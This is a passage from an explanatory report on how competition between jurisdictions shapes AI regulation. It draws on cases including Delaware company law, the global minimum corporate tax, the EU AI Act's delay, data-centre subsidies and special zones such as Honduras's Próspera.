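| National AI programmes | Partly; less dependence on model developers, the same dependence on chip suppliers | No, and they may make it worse | Partly, if the models are good enough |

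## Does competition between jurisdictions weaken AI rules or strengthen them?

Jurisdictions with separate rules compete for companies, jobs and tax revenue. This competition can change the rules, but predictions differ on whether it weakens or strengthens them.

Competition between jurisdictions could lead to a race to the bottom, in which one government relaxes its rules to attract investment, its neighbours relax theirs to keep up, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they wanted. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 opinion article from United Nations University, predicts this for AI. It warns that developers might move their work to places with fewer restrictions, but gives no figures on how many have done so.

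Optimists predict that the strictest large market will set the standard for everyone. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. American law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers couldn't give up such a large market, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide even though no other government has copied them. She argued that this needs a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily leave the market and a product that is expensive to split into versions.

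The last condition is that following one market's strict rule in its other markets too costs a company less than maintaining a separate version for the strict market. If extending the rule would cost $10 million a year and a separate version would cost $15 million, the company saves money by following the rule everywhere. If the separate version costs only $5 million, the company follows the rule only in the strict market.

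Location rules encourage a race to the bottom, because a company can escape them by moving, which gives a government that wants to keep the company a reason to relax them. Market-access rules make the California and Brussels effects possible, because a company must follow them to sell in a market, wherever it is based. But even these rules spread to other markets only if the product is hard to split into regional versions. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. However, it can show a warning label only to European users or switch off a feature in one country.

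### A model of how companies and governments respond

In their 2025 paper *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this competition as a sequence of choices, without equations. They first work through the choices of a single government that takes the rest of the world as given.

1. The government decides whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has police, staff and information.
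2. Companies comply, withdraw or evade the rule. Evasion here means moving the regulated activity abroad while still supplying customers at home.
3. The government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

Rules are harder to evade with cars than with software because customs officers can seize a car at the border. Google Books is a digital example of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then offered the service in Europe as well. European copyright law did not reach the scanning because it covers only acts on European territory.

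The third step often discourages companies from trying the second. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers American companies' data wherever they keep it. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare because companies know governments can respond in this way. The baseline can end in no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

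They next consider what happens when companies can influence other governments. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the gain with its new host through salaries, exports and taxes, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules loose. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives.

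A small jurisdiction has the most to gain from lax rules when the harm spreads beyond its borders. If lax rules in a country with 1% of a bloc's population brought that country €10 million and did €100 million of harm spread evenly across the bloc, the country would bear €1 million of the harm. It would have a net gain of €9 million, while the bloc as a whole would have a net loss of €90 million. Special economic zones can have the same incentive within a single country.

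Rivalry between states also affects AI rules. If governments see a technology as a contest that one country wins at another's expense, they consider how a rule affects that contest as well as whether it protects their citizens. They may loosen rules to help domestic companies, or write rules that keep foreign ones out, and their rivals may retaliate. Companies then face conflicting laws that they can't escape by moving. They have to pay lawyers to understand each law, they lose economies of scale when they make several versions of a product, and they may have to cut users in one region off from users in another.

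Which outcome follows depends on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe four:

| Outcome | When it arises | Their example | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting a product is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection | Potentially high; countries get the rules they prefer and lose little scale |
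| International harmonisation | Conflict is costly, and governments can agree | Cooperation on competition law | Mostly good, if countries join freely and are well informed |
| One jurisdiction's rules everywhere | A large market is strict, one product is much cheaper, and others don't object strongly | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers | Ambiguous; companies keep their scale, but other countries get rules they didn't choose |
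| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta pulling services out of several countries | Ambiguous; depends on whether the national rule is worth higher prices or worse products |

For AI, they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, probably within blocs of friendly countries. They doubt that the Brussels effect will work, because governments regard AI as too important to leave to another government's rules. They think a broad agreement would require something like a consensus that AI threatens humanity.

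The model is useful for sorting cases, but nobody has measured its two main variables for AI, so it can't show how close the world is to any of the four outcomes. The forecast also assumes that access to good data will matter more over time and that the shortage of chips will be easier to solve. If chips remain the bottleneck, the few countries that control them will influence the result more than the model suggests. Jurisdictions have competed for longer over company law and corporate tax, and those cases show where such competition can end.

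### Company law and Delaware

American states have competed over company law for more than a century. The law of the state where a company registers governs relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company operates. Amazon, for example, has its headquarters in Seattle but is registered in Delaware. This is an extreme kind of location rule, because a company can switch to another state's law with a shareholder vote and some paperwork.

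Although fifty states compete to register companies, most large American companies have chosen Delaware, a state of about a million people. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* states that over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, are Delaware companies. The state had 2,287,728 registered entities at the end of 2025 and collected $2.05 billion from the business in its 2025 fiscal year. Delaware's success reinforces itself because its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, has written most of modern American company law. Lawyers everywhere know that law and advise new companies to choose it.

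William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that this was a race to the bottom, since managers pick the state and Delaware profits by pleasing them. The legal scholar Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers cheat shareholders, so managers have a reason to choose good law. Winter's reply has some force in company law, where bad rules mostly harm the people who buy the shares. It doesn't apply well to AI safety, because a dangerous model can harm people who have no dealings with the company that built it, and that harm needn't lower the company's share price.

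Competition intensified in January 2024, when Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas, and other companies left for Texas or Nevada. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum percentage of the stock, up to 3%, before they can sue on the company's behalf. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that a federal court used this rule to dismiss a lawsuit by a Southwest Airlines shareholder who owned 100 shares and had sued over the end of free checked bags.

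Delaware's legislature responded in 2025 by passing SB 21, which limits shareholders' access to company records and narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder (Daily Journal, *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising 'DExit' Trend*, 2026). The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026. Weaker shareholder rights therefore followed a threat of departures, as Cary would have expected, though the law's supporters say it restored predictability.

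Few companies left Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) finds that between January 2024 and the middle of 2026, out of about 3,600 listed American companies worth more than $250 million, 33 left the state and 5 moved there. Delaware's share of new stock-market listings fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. But its share by value in those six months was only 7%, because SpaceX, which listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

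*An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (Verstein, 2026) also covers companies that never list on a stock exchange, which are the majority. About 30% more corporations formed in Delaware in 2025 than in 2024, while the national total stayed flat. Verstein doesn't credit SB 21 with the rise, because it began before the legislature announced the bill.

Shareholders sometimes stop a move. At Texas Capital Bancshares, a proposal to leave Delaware for Texas failed in April 2026 after the two main firms that advise investors on voting opposed it. At Dell, the founder and a private equity firm had enough votes to approve the same move on their own.

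Competition among many jurisdictions can therefore produce a dominant one, as Delaware is for company registration in the US. Delaware could lose that position, as New Jersey did when it tightened its law in 1913 and companies left, so it has a reason to please whoever decides where a company registers. Its dominance also gave it some power over OpenAI, which is a Delaware company. In 2025 the state's attorney general could demand safety conditions before OpenAI restructured, a result that critics of AI companies might welcome.

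### Corporate tax and the 15% minimum

Corporate tax is the best-documented case of governments undercutting one another. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, the average official tax rate on company profits fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019. It was 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026, so the decline has stopped, at least for now.

Even as corporate tax rates fell, revenue from the tax in low-income jurisdictions rose from 0.8% of their economies in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, close to the 3.6% in high-income ones, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). Countries can compete to cut headline rates while the tax base broadens or profits rise. Similarly, concluding that AI standards had fallen would require knowing how governments enforce their AI laws as well as how strict the texts are.

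In 2021, more than a hundred countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million. The minimum works by removing the reason to offer a lower rate. Suppose a group reports $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, the group pays $5 million there and owes another $10 million. The low-tax country can collect that $10 million itself with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The group pays 15% in each case, so a low-tax country that doesn't collect the top-up gives up revenue without saving the group any money.

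This design can work without every tax haven signing, provided enough other countries collect the tax that havens don't. About 60 countries have adopted a version of it, according to Investor.bg's *ОИСР договори изключването на американските компании от глобалния минимален данък*, which cites Bloomberg. The minimum probably doesn't explain the whole pause in the decline in corporate tax rates, because average rates had levelled off by 2020, before the agreement. The OECD's 2024 edition suggested only that anticipation of the minimum may have contributed, according to Transfer Pricing News' *Global minimum tax led to stabilized corporate tax rates*.

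The United States then obtained an exemption. Republicans in Congress threatened a retaliatory tax on companies from countries whose taxes they considered discriminatory, and in June 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies if Congress dropped the proposed tax. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. According to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement On Pillar Two "Side-By-Side" Package* (2026), corporate groups with an American parent can now avoid the two rules that let other countries tax profits earned elsewhere. Countries can still collect top-up taxes on profits earned within their borders.

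American officials argue that their companies already pay comparable minimum taxes at home, including 12.6% to 14% on foreign profits. Even so, the common minimum became weaker for companies from the country best able to retaliate. A similar minimum for AI safety would face a worse version of this problem, since many of the leading frontier developers are American.

### Threats to leave and services withheld

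AI companies have been quicker to threaten to leave a jurisdiction than to leave it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. The start-ups that opposed California's SB 1047 got the veto they wanted without having to relocate. California passed a narrower safety law in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

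A company's threat to leave can influence regulators even if it never moves, so the absence of moves doesn't prove that regulators face no pressure. It does suggest that leaving is hard for a frontier developer, because its researchers are settled where they live and its customers are in large markets.

Leaving would also do little to help a developer avoid the AI Act, a market-access rule that covers any provider whose systems affect the EU market. European legislators in effect began at the third step of the model. Lancieri and colleagues point to one gap in the Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, although it is unclear whether that law applies to training outside the EU. This may give developers a reason to train elsewhere, much as Google had a reason to scan books in America.

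A company can also withhold a product instead of moving. In 2024 Apple and Meta both held back new AI from Europe and blamed its regulations. They complained mainly about the Digital Markets Act and privacy law, and the AI Act played little part. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, and Meta launched its assistant in Europe at about the same time, so for many users the delay lasted months. But the licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released that April, still did not allow companies based in the EU to use them directly.

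There is also some evidence of a Brussels effect. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments to assess serious risks, while Meta refused. A risk assessment done for Europe also benefits people elsewhere who use the same model. But the code resembles what the signatories already did, so it is hard to tell how much it changed their behavior.

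### Tax breaks for data centres

American states have competed for data centres with tax breaks, mostly exemptions from sales tax on equipment. These subsidies looked cheap when data centres were small and few. But data centres employ few people once they are running, and they use a lot of electricity and water.

Some states have begun to reverse course. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions. In June 2025, an electricity company in Ohio told households to expect their bills to rise by $27, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's utility regulator also requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years,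 even if they use less. Without this rule, other customers could end up paying for power lines that a data centre requested and then didn't need.

Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead companies to shop for the cheapest jurisdiction, including abroad. A state has more leverage over a finished data centre than over one not yet built. Virginia, which hosts the world's largest cluster, can probably set higher taxes than a state trying to attract its first data centre.

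These reversals suggest that a race to the bottom can correct itself when voters feel the cost. A household sees its electricity bill every month and can blame the state government for it. Voters would put much less pressure on a government whose lax rules on training mostly harmed people elsewhere.

### Europe's delay

The European Union had planned to apply the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026, but postponed them days before they were due. The new start date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

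Competition was part of the reason the EU postponed duties under the AI Act. In a 2024 report for the president of the European Commission, Mario Draghi criticised the Act and the EU's privacy law as too complex and argued that they were holding Europe back against global competitors. Companies in Europe had made similar arguments when lobbying, and the American government had pressed its allies to deregulate. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, and the EU might have postponed the duties because of this even without foreign competition.

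The same law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, stayed in force. Still, the delay weakens the strongest form of the Brussels effect. Even if companies can't escape a large market's rules by moving, its lawmakers can still decide that the rules cost their own economy too much.

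### Does regulation lose the race?

The case for fewer rules now rests largely on national security. On this view, a country that slows its own developers will fall behind a rival that doesn't. In submissions to the American government in March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google said the outcome of a global competition would depend on policy decisions. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had said that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

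In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters. The position assumes that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow innovation substantially, and that a faster country with fewer safeguards is more secure.

Abiri disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up its safeguards gains only a short-lived advantage. But the figures stop in early 2025, and performance scores don't measure who has more chips or who can put AI to military use.

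Much of the research on the second premise comes from environmental law. Reviews of this research find that regulation has generally had small effects on competitiveness and has sometimes encouraged cleaner technology. This is reasonable evidence that companies exaggerate the cost of rules. But carmakers had years to adapt to new emission limits, and a delay of a few months may matter more to an AI developer than to a carmaker.

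Abiri's case is strongest on the third premise. Powerful models can help attackers break into computers, spread propaganda and perhaps make biological weapons, and others can steal or copy a model that a country built in a hurry. A country that removes the duty to test such a model leaves itself exposed to its own technology. If each government deregulates because it expects the others to, all of them become less safe, which is what "mutually assured" in the title refers to.

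The disagreement depends on how much a country gains from a short lead. If a six-month lead brings only six months of better products, Abiri is right that a country should not trade safety for them. If AI that improves AI could make that lead permanent, it is less reassuring that rivals have caught up so far, and the pressure to deregulate will be much harder to resist. But that possibility also makes a mistake in an untested model more dangerous, so it doesn't clearly support the companies either.

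## What do special economic zones and charter cities show?

Governments can create competing jurisdictions inside their own borders. A special economic zone is an area where a national government allows different tax, trade or business rules. A charter city is a new city that goes further, with wide power to write its own commercial and administrative law. Supporters hope that such places could test AI rules that a whole country would not risk, and that having many of them would make the world harder for anyone to dominate.

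There is a long record of how special economic zones affect growth, and some evidence of how they affect reform. Whether they spread power is a separate question, and the best test so far is a small settlement on a Honduran island.

### The economic record of ordinary zones

In its *World Investment Report 2019*, the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 special economic zones in 147 economies, about half of them in China. Most cover a small area and offer companies quick customs clearance, tax breaks and simpler licences.

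The most careful studies are of China. Jin Wang's *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) compares municipalities that received a zone early with others that received one later. Beijing didn't choose places at random, and a port it picked in the 1980s might have grown quickly anyway, so later recipients make a fairer comparison than places that never got a zone. Wang finds that a zone raised foreign investment per person by about 22% without crowding out domestic investment. Wages rose by about 8% and the cost of living by about 5%, which left workers somewhat better off. Later zones brought smaller gains and distorted companies' choice of location more.

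*Economic reforms and industrial policy in a panel of Chinese cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2016) uses data from 1988 to 2010 to compare how a city's economy changed after it received a national-level zone with how other cities changed over the same years. A zone raised the level of a city's output by about 20%, rather than making it grow faster every year from then on. Most of the increase came from investment in buildings and machinery. The result also held in inland provinces, where the government had assigned zones by administrative rank instead of economic promise.

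Elsewhere the record is weaker. Researchers working with the World Bank, including Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong, gathered data on 346 zones in 22 emerging countries. Few zones publish output figures, so the team used satellite images to measure how much brighter each zone became at night between 2007 and 2012, compared with the rest of the country. Their paper, *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (2019), reports that growth was hard to sustain and that larger zones had an advantage. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, reviewed this evidence in 2021 and concluded that most zones grow at about the national rate, many grow more slowly, and no feature of their rules is reliably associated with fast growth.

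These results are compatible with the Chinese ones because the studies measure different things. The Chinese studies estimate a zone's effects, while the night-light comparison only shows whether a zone grew faster than its country. A zone in a poor region that kept pace with the capital may have been a success. Light is also a crude measure of output, especially for offices. Still, the simplest explanation for the difference is that China's early zones allowed business in an economy that mostly forbade it. A zone has less to offer where private business is already legal. By the same logic, a zone can attract AI developers with lighter rules only if the country around it restricts them a good deal.

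### Shenzhen and what Beijing supplied

Advocates cite Shenzhen more than any other zone. According to Rethink Priorities, Shenzhen had about 30,000 people and an average income of $122 a year when China set up a zone of some 300 square kilometres around it. Over the next four decades the population passed 12 million and income per person rose more than a hundredfold.

Different rules explain only part of Shenzhen's growth. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, which had money, factory owners looking for cheaper labour, and a port that already traded with the world. China gave three other coastal cities, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen, similar status at about the same time. All of them grew, but none as much as Shenzhen.

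The central government also supplied much that a private developer could not. It sent about 20,000 army engineers to help build the city. It let people migrate from the rest of China, though the household registration system normally tied them to their home district, and it let local officials keep more of the revenue they raised. Above all, it protected the zones politically. Conservatives in the Communist Party attacked them as a return to capitalism, and Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader, visited Shenzhen in 1984 and 1992 to defend them.

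Shenzhen did serve as a testing ground for policy. In December 1987 it auctioned the right to use a plot of land, when the national constitution still banned such transfers. A few months later the national legislature amended the constitution to allow them. People who want AI rules to differ between places have this kind of experiment in mind.

It is uncertain how far China's experience would repeat elsewhere. Rethink Priorities notes that China was exceptionally large and exceptionally far from a market economy before its reforms, so a successful experiment could change more and benefit more people. Rethink Priorities also doubts that another success story would be persuasive, since North Korea has not liberalised despite South Korea's growth. A leader who agrees to host a charter city probably already believes in economic liberalisation.

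Beijing could always take back most of Shenzhen's power. The Communist Party chooses the city's leaders, and national laws apply there unless the central government permits an exception. In 2022 Shenzhen passed what was probably China's first local law devoted to the AI industry, which lets companies try out some low-risk products before national standards exist. Officials in both Beijing and Shenzhen therefore write AI rules, but they answer to the same party leadership.

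### The case for going further than a zone

The economist Paul Romer developed the modern idea of a charter city and introduced it in a 2009 talk. In his version, a poor country would set aside empty land and invite a richer, trusted country to help run it. Today's advocates usually give that role to a private developer.

In the model Rethink Priorities describes, the developer buys the land, builds the roads and pipes, and leases plots to residents and businesses. The developer and the host government share the power to appoint a city council, with some seats reserved for the local community or outside auditors. The developer's profit depends on land values, which rise if people want to live there, so it has a reason to choose good rules.

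Rethink Priorities estimated that supporting charter cities would return 127 times the money spent over 50 years, compared with about 1,000 times for the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. In its model, the chance of a negative return was 40% to 50%, and the chance of beating 1,000 was about 5%. Building a city would cost between $500 million and $10 billion, and the host government, investors and developer would have to keep cooperating for decades.

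Mark Lutter, the founder of the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes charter cities, rejects the comparison with ordinary zones. He argues that most zones are industrial parks with tax breaks, and that we can't use them to judge deep reform of a city's commercial law, courts and administration because they never tried it. This is a fair objection to the night-light data, since a sample can't show whether courts matter if no zone in it has its own. But the objection also removes most of the evidence in favour of charter cities. Advocates are left with Shenzhen, Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai, which all had large advantages besides their rules.

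Rethink Priorities thinks the greatest value of charter cities might be what others learn from them, though it is very unsure. It says planning would take years, construction could easily take a decade, and a fair assessment would need at least another decade after that. This delay makes charter cities nearly useless for learning how to govern AI. If planning began in 2026, the first solid findings would arrive in the late 2040s and would concern technology that was long obsolete. Reform zones in existing cities could test a rule much sooner and more cheaply, and Rethink Priorities prefers them for the same reasons.

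### How Próspera's government worked

Honduras went further than any other country in giving a private company a zone to govern. Its Congress passed a law for largely self-governing regions in 2011. Romer was to help oversee them, but he withdrew in September 2012 after the government made a deal with a developer without telling him. The Supreme Court struck the law down the following month. In December Congress removed four of the judges, and in January 2013 it began passing a new version of the law. PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an activist account, describes the removal as a technical coup that cleared the way for the zones. Congress said at the time that it removed the judges because of their ruling on police reform.

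The new law created Zones for Employment and Economic Development, known by their Spanish acronym, ZEDEs. The most detailed description of how they worked is the *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a legal filing by Honduras Próspera, the company behind the best-known zone, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. The filing is partisan, but it quotes the law and the zone's charter at length.

A ZEDE could write its own regulations, collect its own taxes, and run its own police, prosecutors, prisons and schools. Honduras kept control of defence, foreign affairs, elections and passports, and the national criminal code applied unless Congress approved another. In thinly populated areas of certain coastal districts, a landowner could bring land into a zone by making a notarised declaration and registering it. The state could also expropriate land to expand a zone.

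| Body | Who chose it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices | The president named the first 21 members and Congress ratified them; the committee filled later vacancies itself | Approve or reject the zone's rules, settle its taxes within legal limits, remove its chief executive |
| Technical secretary, the chief executive | The committee, from a proposal by the company | Run the zone for a seven-year term and sign agreements that bound Honduras |
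| Council of nine | The company and residents | Approve local statutes and regulations |
| General service provider | A subsidiary of the company, accepted by the council | Collect taxes, run registries and oversee security, under a contract of up to 50 years |
| Próspera Arbitration Center | Founded by the company with retired American judges and legal experts | Decide contract and property disputes, unless the parties chose another arbitrator |

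The company appears in most rows of the table. It proposed the chief executive, helped choose the council, owned the provider of public services and founded the arbitration centre. It was the main landowner, and nobody else could bring land into Próspera without its consent. The first technical secretary, a pastor from Roatán, held a small stake in the company and put it in a blind trust. The filing describes the company's main business as "governance as a service", which it sold for profit.

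Residents did have protections. The agreement they signed included a bill of rights, and the charter capped total taxes at 7.5% of the zone's economic output. Businesses paid an effective rate of 1% on gross income. The zone put 12% of the tax it collected towards national purposes such as the courts and the army. The national committee could also reject the company's rules or dismiss the chief executive.

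But Honduran voters had little control over that committee once it began filling its own seats. The company presents this as protection from political instability and corruption, both of which were common in Honduras. The president who appointed the first members, Porfirio Lobo, and his successor, Juan Orlando Hernández, both supported the zones, and an American court later sentenced Hernández to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking. Insulating the committee keeps a corrupt future president from interfering with it, but also preserves whatever a corrupt sitting president has already arranged.

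Próspera started on 4.7 acres in 2017 and covered 1,027 acres, about four square kilometres, by July 2025. According to the filing, it had just over 300 active legal entities that month, a record. Its chief executive, Erick Brimen, later told the newspaper La Prensa that the project had about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs at its height (*El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*). The two company counts don't match, and neither comes from an independent audit. Rethink Priorities suggested calling Próspera a charter town.

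### Who could end Próspera

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022. It also voted to take the zones out of the constitution, but the change needed a second vote in the next annual session, and Congress never held that vote.

The repeal didn't close Próspera, because the 2013 law guaranteed investors' rights for at least ten years after any repeal. The company, an American business in Roatán, argues that its rights last 50 years. It relies on a 2014 investment treaty in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors in the zones 50 years of stable rules. The company says this promise covers it too, because the zone law gave everyone in a zone the best treatment that Honduras had granted under any international trade agreement.

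A government can also put pressure on a zone without formally abolishing it. Honduras could do this because Próspera depended on the country around it. Honduras Próspera alleges that a bank froze a subsidiary's accounts in June 2022 after pressure from the financial regulator, and that the tax authority stopped issuing tax numbers to the zone's companies. A factory in the zone couldn't import some materials or sell its products abroad. In October 2024 police and local officials chained the gates of a building and demanded payment, while the island's mayor called for local taxes.

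The decisive ruling came on 20 September 2024, when the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous on this but split eight to seven on whether the ruling should apply retroactively, as if the zones had never been lawful, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. The company says that Castro's government stacked the court, and that the board which shortlisted candidates excluded judges who had upheld the zones. The point about exclusions is serious, but Castro's party could not have produced a unanimous ruling alone, because three parties shared out the fifteen seats and five went to the National Party, which had created the zones.

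A friendlier president has not restored the zone either. Nasry Asfura of the National Party took office in January 2026 and has courted foreign investors. On 15 September 2026, Próspera's technical secretary swore in a "civil prosecutor" with powers over tax collection and public order. The state's lawyers responded with a criminal complaint against both men for treason and usurping public functions, El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera* reports. The company then proposed talks and promised to attract more than $1 billion of investment if it can reach a deal to operate, according to its statement in El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The attorney general has since said he is open to conciliation but has to enforce the ruling. Companies in the zones are still operating, but without the legal regime that drew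 them there.

### The investment claim

The company's strongest protection comes from outside Honduras. In December 2022 it used a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic to file a claim against the country at ICSID, the World Bank body that handles disputes between foreign investors and governments.

The company has greatly reduced its claim. *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (Mealey's, 2025) put it at $10.7 billion, which the campaign group Progressive International calculated was two-thirds of Honduras's planned budget for 2023. In its October 2025 filing, the company asks first for its rights back, with compensation for losses until then. Failing that, it wants $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for harassment and damage to its reputation. Its experts reached the $1.63 billion by estimating that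 the business would have been worth $1.69 billion if Honduras had kept its promises, then subtracting the $63.7 million they think it is worth now. *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (Simson, 2026) confirms the reduction, though the older figure still circulates.

Even the lower figure rests mostly on profits the company expected from land and services it had not yet developed. According to la diaria's *Próspera*, the project had initial capital of about $120 million, some of it from the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and from OpenAI's Sam Altman.

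The tribunal has rejected two attempts by Honduras to stop or narrow the case early. In February 2025 it dismissed the argument that the company should have gone through Honduran courts first, which Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* calls unprecedented. Honduras then asked for a separate hearing on jurisdiction, arguing, among other things, that its essential security interests were at stake and that Próspera had not been set up in accordance with the zone law. The tribunal refused in March 2026 because those questions overlap too much with the rest of the case (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*, 2026). The order gives no date for the award, but some expect it in 2028, which seems plausible given how much argument is left.

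Leaving ICSID did not free Honduras from investor claims. Castro's government withdrew in August 2024, but existing cases continued and investors filed a new one the following year. Asfura signed the convention again in March 2026, with membership to resume that August, by which time the country faced 14 pending cases (La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026)). IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that Indigenous, human rights and other civil society groups opposed the return, arguing that the system puts foreign capital above collective rights.

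Próspera shows that a zone can constrain a national government, in a limited way. Congress, a president and a unanimous court all turned against it, but it still operates more than four years after the repeal. A treaty protects it by letting foreign investors bring claims abroad, an option most people in Honduras don't have.

For AI, such protection could be dangerous. Suppose a country promises an AI developer 50 years of stable rules in a zone, and five years later its scientists discover that the developer's models need much stricter testing. The government could still impose the tests, but it might have to pay the developer for lost profits. A small country might decide it can't afford the safety rule.

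### Zones that name AI as a purpose

Several governments now want zones that will attract AI companies or let them try things that ordinary law makes difficult. The zones differ in how much law they may change, and none gives private parties nearly as much control as Próspera does.

Kazakhstan is building a new city, Alatau, north of Almaty. The city has had a special legal regime since July 2026, and the government presents it as a showcase for digital technology, including AI and cryptocurrency payments. Kazakhstan already had a zone with separate law, the financial centre it opened in Astana in 2018, which has a court that draws on English common law. The country's president appoints the centre's governor, and Alatau also owes its status to the national leadership.

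South Korea takes a more cautious approach. Since 2019, regional governments outside the Seoul area have been able to apply for "regulation-free" zones, where named companies may test a product that existing rules forbid or don't cover. A committee under the prime minister decides whether to approve each zone. An exemption normally lasts two years and can be extended, and ministers can withdraw it if the test proves harmful. The current government plans larger regional zones, with AI among the industries it wants to move out of the capital. Those zones could relax the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, only as far as national law allows.

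The United Arab Emirates has dozens of free zones. The most independent are its financial ones, especially the Dubai International Financial Centre, which is exempt from federal civil and commercial law but not from criminal law. It has its own data protection law, and in 2023 it added rules for AI systems that process personal data. Honduras Próspera cites the centre as a model and says the centre hosts over 7,700 companies. But the centre's independence depends on Dubai's ruler, who appoints its president and judges. In September 2021 he abolished its arbitration institute by decree, without warning the lawyers and companies who used it, and moved the cases to another body.

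The American "Freedom Cities" are still a proposal. In 2023 Donald Trump, then a candidate, suggested a contest to charter up to ten new cities on federal land. Lobbyists, some with links to Próspera, have since promoted zones with lighter federal regulation of medicines, nuclear power and other technologies. They have suggested creating these zones through acts of Congress, agreements between states or executive orders. Congress does not appear to have passed a law creating such a city. An executive order could speed up permits and leases on federal land but couldn't repeal statutes.

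| Zone | Rules it may change | Who appoints its rulers | Who can revoke its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alatau, Kazakhstan | Business, investment and digital rules, within its special regime | National authorities, under a strong presidency | The national leadership and legislature |
| Regional zones, South Korea | Specific rules, for named companies and a limited time | Local voters elect regional governors; a national committee grants exemptions | The national government |
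| Dubai International Financial Centre | Civil and commercial law, including data protection; not criminal law | The ruler of Dubai | The ruler of Dubai and the federal authorities |
| Freedom Cities, United States | Undecided; advocates want exemptions from federal regulation | Undecided | Congress, if it creates them by statute |

In each existing case, the national government or a hereditary ruler decides whether the zone continues. A zone may strengthen the central government. A president who controls access to a Freedom City could let a favoured AI company build there under light rules while its competitors wait for permits elsewhere. If Congress also exempted the city from state law, the surrounding state would lose authority over part of its territory. This would strengthen the federal government relative to the states, which is the opposite of what supporters of many jurisdictions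 usually want.

### Competition in governance or escape from democracy?

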